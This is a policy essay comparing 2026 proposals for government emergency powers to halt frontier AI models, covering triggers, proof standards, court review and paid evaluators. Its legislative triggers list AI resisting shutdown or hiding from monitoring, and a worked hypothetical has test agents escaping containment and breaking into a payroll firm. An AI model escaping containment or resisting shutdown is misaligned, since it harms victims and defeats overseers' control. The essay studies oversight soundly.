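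There are still good arguments for acting this way. The benchmark wasn't due until August, and a government that believes it has found a way around a dangerous product's safeguards can't always wait for its own formal process. The controls took effect within hours. Because Anthropic hosted the models, officials could also reverse the decision, and did so in less than three weeks. They had reason to keep the technical details secret, since publishing a bypass would encourage people to try it, but that doesn't explain why they gave the company so little in writing.

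Some of the government's defenders hold Anthropic responsible. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon shouldn't be surprised when the government agrees. The argument has some merit, but it would make a bad rule because it would penalise developers for publishing what their models can do.

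The main objection is that nobody outside the government could tell why the June order applied to this model and not another. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon later labelled it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme concern for security. The order may have been entirely sincere, but without a published threshold, any order against a company the president has quarrelled with looks like a reprisal.

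The episode also changed what the voluntary scheme means. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

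## Who decides, on what evidence and for how long

To replace the improvised order of June 2026 with a settled legal power, a legislature would have to choose whether the trigger is automatic, so that officials must act on a given measurement, or discretionary, so that they are only allowed to. It would also have to choose whether a minister, a regulator or a judge decides, what that person must be convinced of, and how strong the evidence must be. The law would need to state whether the government must show that a system is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe, when the developer can challenge the restriction, and what ends it.

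Five proposals from 2026 differ greatly on who decides, on what evidence and for how long. All five leave the decision to somebody's discretion, so the best evidence on automatic triggers comes from American banking law.

### Bank capital as an automatic trigger

During the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took bigger risks and lost more, and taxpayers eventually paid more than $100 billion. Congress decided that regulators needed less room to wait. In 1991 it passed a rule called prompt corrective action, which requires them to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before the government's deposit insurance fund has to pay. Regulators check several ratios, but the main levels are roughly these:

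| Capital | What regulators must do |
|---|---|
| 8% of risk-weighted assets or more | Nothing extra |
| Below 8% | Demand a plan to restore capital, and limit the bank's growth |
| Below 6% | Also impose at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
| Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Take over the bank within 90 days, unless they document why another course is better |

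More than 300 banks failed between 2008 and 2010. GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of falling capital, and then failed, cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that never went through the process. The main problem was that the rule relied on capital, which usually falls only after a bank's loans, earnings or management have deteriorated. By the time capital fell below the threshold, many banks could no longer be saved. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the best capital category in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and it collapsed.

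Regulators also had discretion to act sooner on other evidence, but this hadn't worked much better, as GAO found that they didn't use it consistently. Officials did credit the automatic rule with making closures more orderly and encouraging banks to raise capital. An automatic trigger can therefore stop officials from waiting once the indicator has moved, but it doesn't help if the indicator moves too late.

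Deaths and financial damage are similarly late indicators for AI, while earlier indicators, such as test scores, produce more false alarms. This favours automatic triggers for small, easily reversed measures, such as a three-day halt to one kind of test, and human judgement for severe ones. Davis-Besse and both banking crises also support setting a deadline for whoever makes those judgements.

### What the government has to prove

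In an ordinary American civil case, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Some claims need much stronger, "clear and convincing" evidence. Courts are usually more lenient when they review an official's decision. They can uphold a decision they disagree with, but they overturn it if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the official ignored something important or gave reasons that don't support the result.

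A law should specify how much risk justifies a restriction, and apply the standard of proof to whether the risk exceeds that level. In the worked example from the section on capability evaluations, limiting a model to vetted users was worthwhile if the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe exceeded 4%. If a judge asks whether the catastrophe will probably happen, the government loses unless the probability is above 50%, and most justified restrictions fail. If the judge asks whether the probability is likely to be above 4%, the government can win with the same evidence.

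The two American proposals with the highest thresholds specify how bad the harm must be (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) but not how likely it must be. A 1% chance of $2 billion in damage (an average loss of $20 million) could therefore count, but a 90% chance of $900 million in damage (an average loss of $810 million) couldn't.

The burden of proof is harder for a government to meet in AI than in banking, because the developer has the logs and the model and employs most of the people who understand it. One solution is to require the government to prove only that a listed event happened, such as a model reaching a computer that the developer has no authority over. The developer would then have to show that it was safe to resume. This is fair only if the events are specific and the first restriction is mild. Otherwise, a company could lose months of work because it can't prove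 that nothing will go wrong.

### The five proposals

Two of the proposals are bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The third is the AEGIS Act, a draft that Anthropic has circulated. The fourth comes from the expert panel that advised California's governor, and the fifth is an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, which would apply to data centres.

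| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing: 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, loss of control, resistance to shutdown, or hiding from monitoring | Homeland security secretary | Developer complies "as soon as practicable" | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | No end date |
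| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | Takes effect when the developer receives it | Hearing at the department; a court only after a final order | Lapses after 45 days, or 90 if final; renewable |
| AEGIS draft | The same harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Depends on the court | The judge decides before any restriction | Not in published accounts |
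| California panel | A company fails to contain a dangerous system | State officials | Immediate | After the order; details left to legislators | Left to legislators |
| UK amendment | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of State | As much notice as possible | High Court | Restart after repairs and new monitoring |

None of the five had become law by early December 2026. Both House bills date from July 23. Rep. Ted Lieu, who sponsors the Kill Switch Act, said it had to pass by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the floor in December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January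 have to be reintroduced.

In November the AEGIS Act was still an early, private draft, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The News International reports that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a competing bill on catastrophic risk. California's panel published its recommendations on November 18, and legislators could introduce bills based on them from December 7. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, told CalMatters that he would move quickly on "real shutdown authority". In May, 11 MPs supported the British amendment but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

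### How long an order could last under the two House bills

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed timetable. If the commerce secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the department has until April 10 to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a full written finding. A final order signed that day lapses on July 14, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

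The secretary must also lift an order early if the developer meets the order's conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. These rules for ending an order are much stronger than those the American government had in June.

The bill is weakest in the first 45 days, because the person who runs the hearing works for the secretary who issued the order. No court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, unless the developer argues that the law is unconstitutional. If the secretary withdraws the provisional order or lets it lapse, a court may never decide whether the evidence justified it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could also end before a judge examines the government's reasons.

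The bill also gives the secretary a reason not to publish testing methods. The secretary must apply any methods the department has published that bear on the danger and attach the results to the finding, but can rely on other reasons if there are none. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would do the technical work.

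Under the Kill Switch Act, a restriction would stay in place if officials did nothing, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would lapse. A developer can petition the homeland security secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and if the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the petition counts as denied. The developer can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for the order and no conditions for lifting it.

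### One break-in under all five

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of a model it already sells. Agents running on the model get out of the test environment and break into a payroll company, which spends $5 million on repairs. Nobody is hurt. The developer tells the government the next morning that it has stopped the test, but nobody else can confirm this yet.

The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. The developer would argue that everything happened during a test. The government could reply that a test takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Anadolu Agency raised the same doubt about the Hugging Face break-in, which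 had given the bill its urgency. If the model weren't yet on sale, the developer could also argue that the bill doesn't apply, because it covers companies that make the technology available to others.

If the government won that argument, the rest of its case would be easy to make. The bill defines loss of control to include any case where a model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, however small the damage. That is broad enough to cover an AI customer service agent that ignores an instruction about refunds. Any order must be proportionate, which should protect companies from a shutdown over something trivial, but the bill lets officials decide what is proportionate.

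Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the incident, because losing control of a model is reportable even if nobody is injured. An order would be harder to justify, because the secretary would have to find that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That finding depends on what could happen next, so the $5 million in actual damage isn't decisive. The developer's best defence would be its claim to have stopped the run. The secretary might answer that customers were still using the same model, or that the developer would soon resume testing in the same faulty environment.

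The AEGIS draft covers models that break containment and reach outside systems, so it would also require a report. But the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, probably before it had seen the developer's logs. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an outside evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The assessment itself might take weeks.

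California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. This developer says it has already contained its system, and the state would need someone to check that claim. The panel's proposals would help because they include a 48-hour deadline for incident reports and, according to Random Length News, shutdown procedures verified in advance.

The British minister could act only if the break-in threatened lives, essential services or national security, and a break-in at one payroll company probably wouldn't. The power would apply to data centres in Britain, wherever the developer is based, so the minister could do nothing about agents running in Texas. If the agents were running in London, shutting down the whole data centre could cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test, although the amendment would let the minister switch off a single AI system instead.

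In this case, the government would most want to stop similar tests for a few days while inspectors confirmed that the run had ended and found out how the agents got out. None of the five proposals clearly allows this. The FRONTIER Act comes close in one respect, because an order can apply to a single use of a model and can end as soon as specified safeguards are in place. But the secretary must find that a catastrophe is imminent even to halt one test for three days.

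### Acting before a catastrophe is imminent

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed independent evaluators, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have tools to "act upstream" by making companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. These tools would be useful because the emergency power applies only once the danger is imminent. Under the bill, evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a model with weak safeguards might fail this test months before anyone could call the danger imminent.

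California's panel proposes letting the state limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research. The state could impose limits without waiting for an accident, but officials would have to decide how much automation is too much, and they have little evidence for setting a threshold.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a permanent commission of seven experts to review plans to expand an AI system's capabilities. The commission could delay those plans in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders. It would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by AI companies. A permanent commission would learn about a model gradually instead of first examining it in an emergency. It would also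 be closer to a licensing system, and companies might move research out of the state to avoid it.

The main objection to letting officials intervene earlier is that they could interfere with product decisions when nobody is in danger. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting early orders to repairs with a deadline, and allowing suspension only when a developer misses it. Nuclear inspectors treat a faulty pump in a similar way.

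### Anthropic's defence of its thresholds

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under the AEGIS draft, the government couldn't block a model that might kill only a few people or cause less than $1 billion in damage. It also points out that the draft's three kinds of risk leave out harms such as fraud. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed involved damage anywhere near $1 billion. The draft might still have applied to such incidents, because the threshold concerns future risk, but a judge would find it hard to infer a future billion-dollar loss from an incident that had cost almost nothing.

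Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the figures came directly from California law, that companies below the threshold would still be liable for the harm they cause, and that the government would keep its other powers, including export controls. He added that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

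California's law uses these figures only for assessments and reports, and gives nobody the power to stop a model, which weakens the first argument, that the number is already in a statute. Legislators could reasonably want a higher threshold for stopping a model than for reporting an incident, or a lower one for a brief halt than for a long suspension. The argument from liability is stronger for ordinary harms, since a court can order a company to pay for $5 million in repairs, but liability does much less about a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

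Cimino's point about export controls suggests a possible gap in the draft. According to press accounts, the draft would bar any other federal agency from suspending a model. But if export controls remain available, the government could repeat the June order without going to a judge. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration that said it was acting against foreign spies might claim that this limit didn't apply. A law meant to replace improvised orders would have to close this gap, or at least require the same published reasons whichever power the government uses.

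The draft is also narrower than its source, the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The framework listed four kinds of risk, including automated research that could accelerate the other three. One of its options would have let a regulator seek a remedy when an evaluation found a "significant" risk of catastrophe, without requiring that it be imminent. Anthropic presented these as choices for policymakers, so it hasn't broken a promise. But the draft proposes less than the framework allowed, even though the summer's break-ins had strengthened the case for acting. It goes further in one respect, since a judge could also halt a model's use inside the company.

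### A judge before the order or after it

Anthropic wants a court to decide before a model goes offline because, in Cimino's words, the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". He compared the arrangement to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and added that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI policy, replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government has to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also points out that even workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. These orders can last at most five days.

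This example supports both sides. It shows that requiring a judge's approval doesn't have to mean weeks of delay. But a judge who acts that quickly has heard only from the government and has little time to understand the evidence. The company's protection then comes from the hearing a few days later, much as it would if an official had signed the first order.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its rulemaking and shutdown powers, in remarks reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also gives the best reason for weakening those provisions, which is that they are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Pentagon.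 According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the June order reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply.

Delay does the most damage in the first hours, while abuse does more the longer an order lasts, so an official should be able to act at once, but the order should end within days unless a judge confirms it. Anthropic's June framework included almost exactly this option, with provisional measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. This approach would protect companies better than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without a court, and it would be faster than the AEGIS draft. Some false alarms would still take a model offline for a few days, although a staged withdrawal could often spare hospitals and other critical users at first.

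A judge's independence matters less if the judge defers to the government on national security, as American courts often do. Legislators could let the court appoint its own technical expert, so that the judge doesn't have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's.

### Evaluators paid by the companies they test

Whoever decides whether to restrict a model will rely on people who have examined it. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. Under the AEGIS draft, evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes the same arrangement.

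This rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but evaluators still have an incentive to report fewer problems, because those that often find them may not get hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

There is good evidence from pollution regulation that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on a random half of a group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories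 exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

There are very few qualified AI evaluators, so assigning them at random might send the wrong team to a biology test. But AI evaluations are also harder to check than particle measurements, which anyone with the right instrument can repeat. Two honest evaluators may disagree about the same model, which makes it easier for an evaluator to give the client the result it wants. California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. Anthropic's June framework also mentioned random assignment and a common fund, and Cimino says the company is still considering how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

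The FRONTIER Act relies on penalties for evaluators who do poor work. The government must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't carry out. But revocation comes after the failure, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the evaluator only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection from lawsuits is sensible, since nobody would do the work if one missed flaw could cost them billions. But the developer also pays the evaluator, so the evaluator has little to lose from being lenient until something goes badly wrong.

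### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute approaches these questions from the side of those whom an emergency power might harm. Its concern is mainly with state governors, whose emergency laws were often written for floods and enemy attacks. Some of these laws let a governor suspend regulations or seize private property during any "man-made" disaster, which could include an AI incident. Cato wants four limits:

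- The trigger should be an objective finding that someone can verify, perhaps by a technical body independent of the company involved.
- A declaration should lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it.
- Each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
- The law should list which powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones.

Cato argues that legislators should set these limits before an emergency, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and the question had become partisan.

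The demand for an objective trigger is convincing when the trigger is an event, such as the break-in in the payroll case, which both sides can check. The demand is harder to meet when the trigger is a capability, because an independent body may need weeks to confirm what a model can do. Cato would not let a company's own warning justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny. Under that rule, a governor couldn't have declared an emergency based only on OpenAI's announcement in August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Waiting for confirmation would have been reasonable then because the company was cooperating, but it would be riskier if a company raised the alarm and then continued its work.

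Legislative approval makes sense for broad powers over the public. It suits an order against one model less well, because legislators would be voting on technical evidence about a single company, which may have donated to their campaigns. A judge is better placed to decide such cases. Congress could still receive a copy of each order, as the FRONTIER Act requires within three days.

Restrictions can outlast their end dates. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Renewal can become routine, especially when officials would be blamed if they let an order lapse and something went wrong. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for a new finding helps, but the secretary who makes the finding also wants the renewal. A stronger rule would require more evidence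 each time or have a different judge hear each request. If a model is still dangerous after six months, the government should have to move the case from emergency powers to an ordinary regulatory process, where the developer, its customers and its critics could all be heard.
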